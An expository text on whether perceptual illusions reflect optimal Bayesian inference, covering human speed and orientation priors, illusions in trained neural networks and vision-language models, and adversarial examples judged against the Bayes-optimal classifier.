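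Orientation is easier to measure than speed, because a single photograph contains many edges. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011), in *Cardinal Rules*, found that horizontal and vertical edges are the most common in photographs. The priors they inferred from people's judgments of orientation also peaked around those orientations.

Hahn and colleagues drew a different conclusion from another experiment, in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds and reproduced their orientation. With all five durations combined, the best-fitting prior was close to uniform, like the set of orientations shown in the experiment, but the precision of people's vision closely followed the distribution of orientations in photographs. The best-fitting loss raised the error to a power of about 8, rather than the usual 2. The two experiments used different stimuli and methods, so they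 may not conflict. But a match between people and photographs can evidently appear in the prior in one model and in the precision in another.

Kim and Burge (2018), in *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes*, measured a prior from photographs instead of fitting one to people's responses. The prior was for tilt, the direction in which a surface slants away from the viewer. They calculated 600 million tilts from stereo photographs with a measured distance at every pixel. The most common were those of the ground and of upright surfaces such as the sides of tree trunks.

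People viewed thousands of small patches from these scenes and set a pointer to the tilt at the center of each. Kim and Burge compared these settings with the estimates of an ideal observer that minimized squared error using local gradients in brightness, texture and the difference between the two eyes' images. They did not fit any of its parameters to the human data.

People often mistook oblique tilts for the common ones. When the true tilt was 60°, the most frequent wrong answers were 0° and 90°. The model's errors were distributed similarly and correlated with people's errors on individual patches. The experiment showed all tilts equally often, so people could not have learned the preference from it. A habit of setting the pointer to round angles is also an unlikely explanation, because the same people gave accurate answers for artificial flat surfaces with the same tilts.

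Measuring a natural prior for speed is harder. The speed of an image on the retina depends on movements of the eyes, head and body as well as on moving objects. People also move their eyes in response to what they see, so perception affects the distribution researchers want to measure. According to Zhang and Stocker, existing measurements differ in detail but all show that slow speeds are more common and that fast speeds form a long tail.

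Even an accurate measurement of speeds would not show what causes an illusion, because natural scenes have many regularities and an illusion that fits one of them may come from another.

### Controlling the whole training history

Researchers can specify every input to an artificial network, but they cannot choose everything a person has seen. They have come closer with animals. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* (2026) describes classic experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by only horizontal or only vertical lines and behaved as if blind to the orientation they had not experienced.

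Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, did this for motion with a small network called MotionNet. They took 200 grayscale photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes and slid patches of them across a 32-by-32-pixel window for six frames. The patches moved in eight directions at eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame. They made 1,000 sequences for each of the 64 combinations, or 64,000 in all. They used 70% of the sequences for training and the rest for validation and testing.

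MotionNet had one layer of 128 filters, each covering a small area over all six frames, and an output layer with one unit for each combination of speed and direction. After training, it chose the correct combination for about 80% of new sequences, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It was also right about half the time on film of a drive through a busy city.

MotionNet had no slow-speed prior to learn, because all speeds were equally common in its training data. Yet it estimated that low-contrast gratings moved more slowly than high-contrast ones. It also reproduced the rhombus illusion for thin, faint shapes but not for fat ones.

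Rideaux and Welchman traced the speed illusion to the network's parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and then adds a fixed number, the offset. Lowering the contrast shrinks the weighted inputs but leaves the offsets unchanged, so the offsets have more influence on the answer. In the output layer, the offsets were higher for slow speeds.

The offsets reflect a connection between speed and contrast in natural images. Neighboring parts of a scene tend to have similar brightness. A slow window moves only a short distance in six frames, so brightness varies less over the sequence than it does with a fast window. In 5,000 sequences, the correlation between speed and this variation in brightness, or contrast, was 0.19. Low contrast was therefore weak evidence of slow motion, even though slow and fast motion were equally common.

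Rideaux and Welchman tested this explanation by training several more networks. When they altered the training sequences so that slow ones had the higher contrast, the offsets favored fast speeds and the network estimated faint gratings as faster. Blurring the training images, which makes neighboring pixels more alike, strengthened the preference for slow speeds, and sharpening them weakened it. They also trained one network with twice as many of the slowest sequences as of the fastest, and another with the opposite ratio, and both underestimated the speed of faint gratings.

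MotionNet developed a similar preference among directions. More of its filters responded best to horizontal or vertical motion than to diagonal motion, although all directions were equally common. After training on the same photographs rotated by 45°, the filters preferred diagonal motion. With random dots, which have no dominant orientation, the preference disappeared. So the preference for certain directions of motion came from the orientations of edges in the photographs.

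A Bayesian analysis can accommodate these results. An ideal observer for MotionNet's training data would have a uniform prior over speeds but would still use contrast as evidence, through the likelihood. The 2002 model instead treated low contrast only as a source of uncertainty. Rideaux and Welchman also accept a Bayesian description but argue that earlier models used the wrong source of prior knowledge. However, they did not calculate the ideal observer for their training set, so the network's illusion could be larger or smaller than optimal. The gratings that fooled MotionNet had contrasts of 0.2% to 4%, whereas the human data used for comparison came from contrasts of 5% to 80%.

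### Testing the contrast explanation on people

If people have a slow-speed prior, anything that makes their measurements less reliable should make motion look slower. If they have instead learned that low contrast goes with slow motion, only low contrast should have this effect. Rideaux and Welchman tested these predictions with eight people, who compared a steadily moving grating of 50% contrast with one of three others. The first differed only in speed, the second had 10% contrast, and the speed of the third fluctuated randomly from frame to frame around its average.

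The low-contrast grating looked slower (p = 0.002), but there was no clear bias for the fluctuating one (p = 0.18), and the two conditions differed significantly (p = 0.008). Yet a slow-speed prior should have produced a larger illusion with the fluctuating grating, because people's judgments were less precise with it than with the low-contrast one.

This is evidence against a general slow-speed prior, but the less precise choices do not show at what stage the extra uncertainty arose. If people measured the speed at each moment well and lost precision later, when averaging or comparing the gratings, a prior acting on the measurements would have had no extra effect. With only eight people, the experiment could also have missed a small bias.

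Zhang and Stocker cite the MotionNet study as a dissenting result and present their own as support for the slow-speed prior. They point to the agreement between behavior and neurons, and to the measurements in which slow speeds are more common. They also cite experiments in which low contrast made speeds harder to discriminate, as the prior-based explanation requires. This effect was not evident in the data they fitted, and they suggest that the experiment behind those data had too few trials per condition to measure it well.

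Their neural recordings did not vary the contrast, so they do not settle what causes the contrast illusion. They do give a reason to doubt that MotionNet's "slow world" was slow enough. Under a prior proportional to 1/v, the slowest speed in the training set would be almost five times as common as the fastest, but for that network it was twice as common. This does not explain, however, why the network trained on more fast sequences also underestimated speed. Natural scenes probably contain both regularities, and an ideal observer would use both. The MotionNet experiments show that the illusion can arise without a slow-speed prior, so the illusion alone is poor evidence that people have one.

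### Percepts that move away from the prior

A prior usually pulls estimates toward common values, but some perceptions shift away from them. The best-known example is the size-weight illusion. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects are usually heavier, so a simple Bayesian observer who combined that expectation with the felt weight would judge the larger one heavier.

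Efficient coding can explain such shifts. Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, predicted that perception is often biased away from the observer's prior beliefs. Efficient coding represents common values more precisely, so noise of a fixed size in the internal signal corresponds to a smaller range of stimuli on the common side than on the rare side. The likelihood therefore has a longer tail toward rare values, which can pull the posterior's mean in that direction.

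The formula that Hahn and colleagues use for small noise and squared error makes this exact. With P for the prior and primes for slopes,

bias = (1/J) × (log P)′ + (1/J)′.

The first term pulls estimates toward common values. Under the coding rule that Zhang and Stocker used, J is proportional to P², so the first term is proportional to P′/P³ and the second to −2P′/P³. The second term has the opposite sign and is twice as large, so the total bias points away from the prior's peak.

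This explanation accounts for known errors in perceived orientation, as Wei and Stocker reported in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* (2012). Bays (2024), in *Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding*, extends the approach to the size-weight illusion, using the natural correlation between objects' sizes and weights.

But the direction of the bias also depends on the loss. Suppose the speed prior is proportional to 1/v and the noise has a width of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Away from the ends of the range of speeds, an observer who reports the posterior's peak typically answers 78% of the true speed, and one who reports its mean typically answers 113%. A researcher who could choose the loss after seeing the data could therefore explain either underestimation or overestimation with the same prior and noise.

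### The charge of just-so stories

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, made this flexibility their main complaint. They argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and losses in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian theories become unfalsifiable. If the data had come out differently, they wrote, researchers would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that people are close to optimal. They also objected that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler ones in which people use rules that work well enough.

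Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared the framework with specific alternatives.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the target is the Bayesian framework or a particular model. The framework is flexible. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) shows that several existing accounts of how people perceive probabilities are the same Bayesian model with different priors and encodings. But a model that fixes some of its parts can fail. *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) proves that an observer who reports the posterior mean under a correct prior cannot overestimate every value on average, because the average estimate must equal the average true value, whatever the noise.

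An experiment on hearing shows both the danger and the limits of fitting a prior afterward. *Characterizing the Impact of Category Uncertainty on Human Auditory Categorization Behavior* found that the actual distributions of the sounds did not fully predict how listeners categorized them. Priors fitted to each listener accounted for the choices almost perfectly, but only in a model where listeners chose each category with a probability equal to its posterior probability. That rule does not maximize accuracy. If the posterior probabilities of two categories are 70% and 30%, it is right 58% of the time, while always choosing the likelier category is right 70% of the time. The model that always chose the likelier category fitted poorly even with fitted priors.

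Rahnev and Denison (2018) collected many more failures in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*. Their eight classes include badly placed decision criteria, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and giving the wrong weights to different senses. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models that explain behavior across many tasks. Such a catalog refutes the claim that perception is optimal in general, but it doesn't settle whether a particular illusion results from correct inference.

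### Whether a prior has to match the world

Several of these studies treat a prior as correct if it matches the frequencies in the environment. Feldman disputes this in *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* He points out that in traditional Bayesian philosophy, a probability expresses a degree of belief, and there is no such thing as a "true" prior.

Copying observed frequencies into a prior can also be a mistake when experience is limited. Someone who has seen 20 objects, none moving faster than 10 degrees per second, should not give faster motion a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change that belief. If they initially considered all possible frequencies of fast objects equally likely, the probability that the next object is fast is 1 in 22.

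Still, researchers need to know the actual frequencies to claim that an observer performs as well as possible. If the true speeds have a width of 10 instead of the assumed 5, the observer who halves every measurement has a mean squared error of 31.25 and would do better to report the raw measurements, with an error of 25. That observer draws the correct conclusion from a mistaken prior, so researchers have to choose whether "optimal" means reasoning correctly or performing well.

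A study that checks a prior against measured frequencies also has to choose which environment to measure them in. In the orientation experiment that Hahn and colleagues analyzed, the fitted prior resembled the distribution of orientations in the laboratory stimuli, while people's precision resembled the distribution in natural photographs. A researcher would therefore call that prior right when comparing it with the experiment but wrong when comparing it with lifelong experience.

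### What a claim of optimality needs

Researchers who claim that a bias is rational should state the task, the available information, the loss and the relevant environment before comparing ideal with observed behavior. They should base the prior on evidence other than the responses it explains, as Kim and Burge did by measuring surface tilts. If they have to fit the prior, they should then keep it fixed and use it to predict new behavior. Zhang and Stocker tested their fitted prior on trials they had left out of the fit, but these came from the same conditions. Predicting behavior in a different task would be a harder test.

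Experimenters should vary the noise, preferably in more than one way. In motion experiments, varying only the contrast is a poor choice, because contrast may be evidence about speed as well as a source of noise. Experimenters should also look for other regularities that could produce the same behavior. With a trained network, they can remove a suspected regularity from the training data and retrain, as Rideaux and Welchman did.

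Finally, the claim needs a rival explanation and a possible result that would count against it. A simple rule of thumb may predict the same errors as the ideal observer in most conditions, so the useful experiments are those where their predictions differ. If people depart from the ideal observer's predictions in those experiments, changing the prior to fit their responses produces a new hypothesis, which needs new data.

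## Visual illusions in trained networks

Visual illusions often cause artificial neural networks to make the same errors as people. One explanation is that both have learned what is common in the world and make good use of that knowledge. But a network may also give a human-like answer because of its design, or because its training data included descriptions of the illusion.

### Orientation in image classifiers

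In *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks trained only to name the objects in photographs share people's greater precision in judging orientations near horizontal and vertical.

They measured this precision with Fisher information, calculated from the network's responses. A trained classifier responds identically each time it receives the same image, so they had to assume some noise. They gave every unit independent Gaussian noise of the same size. If rᵢ(θ) is the response of unit i to orientation θ and the noise has a variance of 1, the Fisher information is

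J(θ) = Σ (drᵢ/dθ)².

Suppose turning a pattern by one degree changes the responses of two units by 0.3 and 0.4 near horizontal, but by 0.1 and 0.2 near diagonal. J is then 0.25 near horizontal and 0.05 near diagonal. The smallest difference an observer could reliably detect from these units would be about 2.2 times as large near diagonal as near horizontal.

J peaked at horizontal and vertical in the early layers of the classifier AlexNet. It was roughly proportional to the square of each orientation's frequency in natural images, as efficient coding predicts. Benjamin and colleagues then added output units and trained them to report orientation from the network's responses. When the images were noisy, the reports shifted away from horizontal and vertical, as people's do, and the shift grew with the noise.

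A second experiment concerned the angle between two lines. Small angles are common in natural scenes, and people tend to overestimate them. This tendency may help explain the Zöllner illusion, in which parallel lines seem to tilt when crossed by short slanted strokes, and the Hering illusion, in which straight lines seem to bend in front of a fan of radiating lines. VGG16, another classifier, was most sensitive to small angles. Using tens of thousands of drawings of crossed lines, Benjamin and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate the orientation at each point of an image from VGG16's responses. On both illusions, the decoder's errors were in the same direction as people's.

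The study concluded that similar illusions emerge in any optimal system with limited resources. However, it did not vary the resources, and the decoder's errors may have come partly from the drawings used to train it.

### Four possible causes and their controls

An illusion in a network can have at least four causes:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned image statistics | Retrain the network on altered images | The illusion changes to match the new images |
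| Architecture | Test the network before training | The illusion is already present |
| Limited capacity | Vary the network's size but not its training | The illusion is weaker in larger networks |
| Text about famous illusions | Alter or disguise the pictures | The usual answer persists when the picture no longer supports it, or disappears when the figure is unfamiliar |

Several causes can act together, so evidence for one does not exclude the others.

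Henderson and Serences (2021) applied the first two controls to orientation in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*. They trained 12 copies of VGG16 on photographs rotated by 0°, 22.5° or 45°, and hid the edges of each photograph behind a soft circular mask. Each network became most sensitive near the orientations most common in its training images. Untrained networks had almost no preference, except for a weak one for horizontal and vertical in the later layers. In the deepest layer, the preference for horizontal and vertical was more than five times as large in a standard trained network as in the untrained ones.

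Learned statistics therefore explain most of the effect. Rideaux and Welchman reached a similar conclusion about MotionNet's preferred directions by rotating its training images. The match with efficient coding is inexact, though, because in the deeper layers of the standard network, sensitivity peaked about 5° to either side of horizontal and vertical and dipped in between.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a larger role for architecture. Their untrained networks did not show the human pattern, but networks trained on photographs rotated by 45° still had some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations. This came partly from a type of layer that combines responses from overlapping patches on a rectangular grid. An untrained network can therefore be an incomplete control, and it helps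 to also test a feature that the grid should not affect, such as hue. When the researchers shifted the hue of every training photograph by 90° on the color wheel, the network's sensitivity to hue shifted with it.

### Limited capacity or limited training

Efficient coding would make these biases look like a rational response to limited capacity, but Benjamin and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of bias in networks with ample capacity.

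They trained a network to copy 32-by-32-pixel patches of photographs. The network only multiplied the pixels by a matrix, and the right matrix would have copied every patch perfectly. Yet during training the network was more sensitive to the patterns that varied most from patch to patch, because gradient descent learns these first.

A simplified calculation shows why. If a pattern has variance λ and the network copies it with weight w, the average squared error is λ(1 − w)². Each small training step increases w in proportion to λ(1 − w). Starting from zero, and with a suitable unit of time, the weight after training for a time t is

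w = 1 − exp(−λt).

Suppose one pattern has four times the variance of another. When the weight for the higher-variance pattern has reached 98% of its correct value, the weight for the other has reached only 63%. Both would reach 100% with unlimited training.

The data did not justify this difference. Each patch has 1,024 pixels, so 1,024 linearly independent patches are enough to determine the correct matrix. The training set had more than 100,000 patches. If those patches covered every pattern, a learner that solved the equations directly would have copied all the patterns equally well.

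In another experiment, a network learned to classify the orientation of gratings. Some orientations were more common than others, but Benjamin and colleagues removed more of the labels for the common ones so that the training set gave the same total information about each orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. These results weaken the 2019 claim, because a network's sensitivity can match image statistics without being the best use of limited resources. The 2022 study suggests that optimality could instead mean the best possible performance after limited experience, but it does not test the networks against that standard.

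To test capacity directly, researchers need networks that differ only in size, but the networks in published comparisons often differ in other ways too. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) describe small networks that reproduced many classic illusions but not the gradient illusion, while state-of-the-art networks reproduced the gradient illusion but showed little or no effect for others. The small and state-of-the-art networks may also differ in design and training.

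### Generative models and the Thatcher illusion

A generative model produces new images that resemble its training data, so it has to learn which images are likely. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) examined this knowledge in 25 image and video generators using their loss, which is their average error when recovering an image from noisy versions of it. Loss tends to be lower for images that are more likely under what the model has learned, but it also depends strongly on an image's complexity, so Fukiage compared each original image with an edited version of the same scene.

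The edited faces had their eyes and mouths turned upside down. In the Thatcher illusion, such a face looks grotesque when upright, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. Fukiage put people's ratings and the models' losses on a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation for the whole task. People rated the edited faces as less natural by 2.73 units when upright and 1.09 when inverted. The models' losses rose by a median of 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. Across the 280 pairs of faces, the median correlation between a model's losses and people's ratings was 0.75, and the highest was 0.84.

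Learned statistics are a plausible cause, since photographs rarely show upside-down faces, but Fukiage did not retrain any models on altered photographs to test this. The results are evidence against two of the other causes. One family of models showed the effect after training only on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with category labels, so those models had no text about the illusion to learn from. The effect was also stronger in the larger models of this family, whereas an effect caused by limited capacity should be weaker in larger models.

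The models' responses matched people's less closely for lighting. Fukiage mirrored the floors of computer-generated scenes so that the shadows or reflections no longer fit the objects. People objected to a wrong shadow under a teapot but tolerated one under a shape with no obvious asymmetry, and the models' responses showed the same pattern. People also objected strongly to reflections of slightly the wrong color, which had much less effect on the models. Across all the lighting scenes, the median correlation was only 0.33.

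### Mechanisms for the Rotating Snakes

The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of rings that seem to turn, especially when the viewer's eyes move. Scientists have proposed several explanations, including differences in how quickly neurons respond to light and dark areas, but have not agreed on one.

In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten networks that estimate motion from video. They imitated eye movements by shifting the picture 15 to 120 pixels between frames, then compared each network's output with the rotation that people report seeing. Nine of the ten networks detected real rotation, but only one, Dual, partly reproduced the illusion. It did so for gray and blue-yellow versions, but often indicated the opposite rotation for red-green ones. When Rosario and colleagues rearranged the shades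 in the gray and blue-yellow versions, which removes the illusion for people, Dual's output no longer matched the illusory rotation.

Dual has one pathway for moving patterns of brightness and another for more complex features, including color. A later stage combines local motion signals over several passes. Rosario and colleagues examined these parts separately and found that both pathways contributed to the illusion and that the later stage was essential. In *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) report that simpler detectors of moving brightness are enough to produce the Ouchi illusion, in which a central patch seems to slide against its surroundings. None of the ten networks accounted well for a third type, in which patterns seem to rotate even when people look straight at them. These are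 candidate mechanisms for human vision, and the reversed result for red-green pictures suggests that Dual's mechanism differs from the human one in some respect.

### Models that have read about illusions

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and their training text includes many explanations of famous illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles appear to differ in size because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model that recognizes the figure can answer that the two circles are equal without comparing them.

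In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested eight models on pictures that resemble ten illusions but contain none, such as an Ebbinghaus figure in which one central circle really is larger. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, reported illusions in most of these pictures and sometimes in plain control pictures.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, asked separately what each figure was really like and how it appeared. For genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75% of the time and Claude 3.5 61% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. The researchers then altered the illusions each model had answered correctly so that the apparent difference was real. On these pictures, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly only 14% of the time, and Claude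 3.5 never did. The most common answer among the 52 human participants was correct for every altered picture. But Claude 3.5 did almost as badly when the researchers removed the surrounding shapes, so recognizing a famous figure cannot be its only problem.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models misjudge illusions for different reasons. They altered 27 illusions so that the correct answer changed, and made matching controls without the parts that cause the illusion. They counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% on the original illusions to 4% on the altered ones. Independent guesses would have scored 25%, so GPT-5 consistently gave the wrong answer, probably the one it had learned for the original figure. On the controls its accuracy fell from 97% to 52%, so it also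 had some difficulty with the changes themselves. The Qwen models' accuracy fell less on the illusions than on the controls, which suggests that their main problem was visual. Larger models were not consistently better.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) argues that models make such errors because almost all the illusions in public data are genuine, so models have rarely encountered altered ones. If so, a model that has to guess would be right to expect a genuine illusion, but not to ignore a clear difference in the picture.

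Newer models still report illusions in some pictures that contain none. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. In the Kanizsa figure, notches cut into disks suggest a triangle. Turning the notches outward removes the triangle, but the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported movement in 94% to 100% of their answers about an Ouchi pattern without the feature that causes the illusion.

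The models did better on size and brightness. They almost always answered that the central circles in the Ebbinghaus controls were equal, and Sonnet detected real 10% differences at least 99% of the time. However, those differences appeared only in controls without the surrounding shapes, so the experiment did not repeat the test that GPT-5 failed, in which a familiar illusion has an unfamiliar answer.

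Watanabe also varied the instructions in eight steps, from a false statement about the picture to the true answer. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked about physical fact, but almost 90% of the time when asked about appearance, even after being told the true answer. Memory of the usual answer does not fully explain this. For 13 of the illusions, Watanabe reversed the elements that cause the effect, so that the illusion favored the other side. With reasoning turned on, 85% of Sonnet's answers that named a side still named the one the illusion favored, compared with the 50% expected from a fixed preference for one side. Sonnet may have had a visual bias like people's or learned how people describe such figures in general.

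### An illusion the models could not name

An obscure illusion better controls for what models have learned from text. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a short slanted line that points toward the top dot in a column of 11. Viewers say which dot the line would hit if extended. None of the four models asked to name the illusion could do so in 80 attempts.

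The answers of 131 people averaged 4.2 dots below the correct one. Five models erred in the same direction, with average errors of 4.9 to 7.8 dots. But the correct dot was at the top, so errors could only be in that direction. A model that always chose the middle dot would have been off by 5, which is close to the average error of two of the models. A preference for the middle cannot explain the largest errors, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the correct dot elsewhere.

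Watanabe and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A linear calculation on the output of the part that processes images could locate the correct dot with an average error of about 0.7 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 from the bottom. In the middle layers of the language part, the correct answer was briefly the most likely one, but later layers replaced it with answers near the middle of the column. Telling the model to ignore prior knowledge made no difference.

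### From a shared illusion to a rational model

Human illusions have often not been shown to be optimal inferences, so a network with the same illusions does not necessarily reason well. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that scientists usually do not know whether an illusion is a flaw in the visual system or a useful feature. People also differ greatly in how strongly they experience each illusion, and some do not experience certain ones at all.

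Even if a human illusion is optimal, a network can share it for a different reason. Qwen2.5-VL-32B made the same kind of error as people although it had accurate information about the line, so its answer was not the best use of that information. A model that reports a Kanizsa triangle may simply have recognized the figure. The same caution applies when slight changes to an image sway both people and models.

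A network can also reason well without having human illusions. In the earlier speed example, when the noise was as wide as the prior, the ideal observer halved its measurements. If the noise were a tenth as wide, its estimates would be 99% of the measured speeds, and it would have almost no illusion. A network that receives exact pixel values may have much less noise than a human eye, so its best estimates would differ from people's.

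The Rotating Snakes are a real example. The standard motion networks estimated little or no motion when the picture stayed still, and when Rosario and colleagues shifted it, their estimates mostly matched the shift. Both results are closer to the truth than the rotation people see. This does not prove that the networks reason well in general, just as GPT-5's correct answers about famous illusions did not show that it had compared the shapes.

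Whether an inference is good also depends on the images a network learned from. Henderson and Serences trained networks on photographs rotated by 45°, and these networks, unlike people, were most sensitive to diagonal lines. An ideal observer for the rotated photographs would also have to expect diagonal lines, even though this sensitivity would count as a failure in a comparison with people.

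## Adversarial examples compared with the best possible classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model changes its answer. For instance, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label an altered copy "airplane". Researchers have known about this weakness for more than a decade but disagree about its cause. The network may have learned badly, or it may be making good use of information that people overlook.

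In classification, the ideal observer is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input, given the true distribution of the data. No rule is more accurate on average. If a tiny change to an image flips this classifier's answer, a network that makes the same switch may have learned its task well. If only the network's answer changes, the problem lies in what the network learned. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the first arguments on either side relied on indirect evidence.

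### Bugs or features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to features that truly predict the label. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after the worst change an adversary is allowed to make. Useful features that are not robust improve accuracy on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse their correlation with the label.

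A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose there are two equally common classes of 10,000-pixel images. Each pixel averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel identifies the class only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all the pixels averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time, and no classifier can do better. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.04 toward the other class, a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, this classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%.

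To find out whether networks use such features in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which most labels looked wrong to a person. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. A clear picture of a dog might be labeled "ship". A new network trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on unaltered photographs with the correct labels, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing.

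In a second version, the new label depended on the old one. For example, every altered picture of a dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would get every ordinary test photograph wrong, but the trained network got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must therefore have contained information about the real classes.

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* with altered images that contained no such information. They fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network of the same design 0.8% of the time. Images altered in the standard way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment, a network trained on the new images classified 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the standard alterations. The network trained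 on the new images had learned the visible content instead, so it called a dog a "frog", as its training labels did.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the best classifier is obvious. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a classifier that uses average brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came from memorizing the wrong labels.

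Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that fixing the bugs would not remove the examples that exploit such features. Both sides therefore accepted that some adversarial examples come from bugs and others from useful features. They could not settle whether networks that classify realistic images are more fragile than they need to be, because nobody could compute the best classifier for CIFAR-10.

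### Images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, got around this problem by generating images from distributions that they knew exactly. They used a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model of the images in one class. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the images in a class, such as smiling faces, occupy only a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. The model approximates that surface with many flat patches. An image x from one patch has the form

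x = μ + Az + noise,

where μ is the patch's center, the columns of A are the few directions in which its images vary a lot, and z is a short list of random numbers. The noise is small and independent in every pixel. Richardson and Weiss used ten directions per patch for faces and six for handwritten digits.

They fitted one model to photographs of smiling celebrities, for example, and another to photographs of celebrities who were not smiling, then drew new training and test images from the two models. They made 12 data sets of faces and three of digits this way, each with two equally common classes. The models give the exact probability of any image, so the Bayes-optimal classifier simply picks the class under which the image is more probable. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every data set.

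The measure of robustness was the average size of the change needed to flip a correct answer, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For faces, people could hardly see the changes when the average was below 1.5, while changes of around 3 visibly altered the face.

### When the best classifier is fragile

Richardson and Weiss proved that the best classifier is robust for some distributions and fragile for others. In the simplest robust case, the two classes are Gaussians with the same small width in every direction and centers a distance d apart. The best classifier picks the class with the nearer center. Almost every image lies close to its own center, so an adversary has to move it about d/2 to change the answer.

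The same limit applies to mixtures of factor analyzers if the noise is equally small in all the patches and their matrices A stretch by the same amounts. The best classifier then picks the class with the nearest patch. Let d now be the shortest distance between patches of different classes. An image starts almost on its own patch and at least d from any patch of the other class. A change of size δ can move it at most δ away from its own patch and at most δ closer to the other class, so the answer cannot flip until δ reaches d/2. On one of the face data sets, the average distance from an image to the nearest patch of the other class was 6.2, and the best classifier's answers flipped after changes averaging 3.3.

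This argument does not involve the number of pixels, so Richardson and Weiss reject the theory that having many pixels makes adversarial examples inevitable. But the noise has to be small compared with d. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the classes have equal widths and their centers are 4 apart, but the noise alone typically has a length of 100. A change of length 4 can therefore flip the best classifier's answer and still be too small to notice against the noise.

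The best classifier can also be fragile when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. A single measurement x is enough to show this. Suppose that x follows a Gaussian with a width of 0.01 in the narrow class and a width of 1 in the wide class, that both are centered on zero, and that the classes are equally common. The boundary lies where the two densities are equal:

100 × exp(−x²/(2 × 0.01²)) = exp(−x²/2).

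Taking logarithms gives x² = 2 ln(100)/9,999, so x is about ±0.030. The best classifier classifies points between −0.030 and 0.030 as "narrow" and all others as "wide", and it is right 98.7% of the time. But every member of the narrow class that it classifies correctly is within about 0.030 of the boundary. Moving any of them 0.05 farther from zero, a twentieth of the wide class's width, changes the classification.

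The new answer is also a sound inference. At x = 0.05, the wide class is about 2,700 times as probable as the narrow one, so an observer with no reason to suspect tampering should answer "wide". Someone who could not see a difference of 0.05 would think the classifier had made an obvious mistake.

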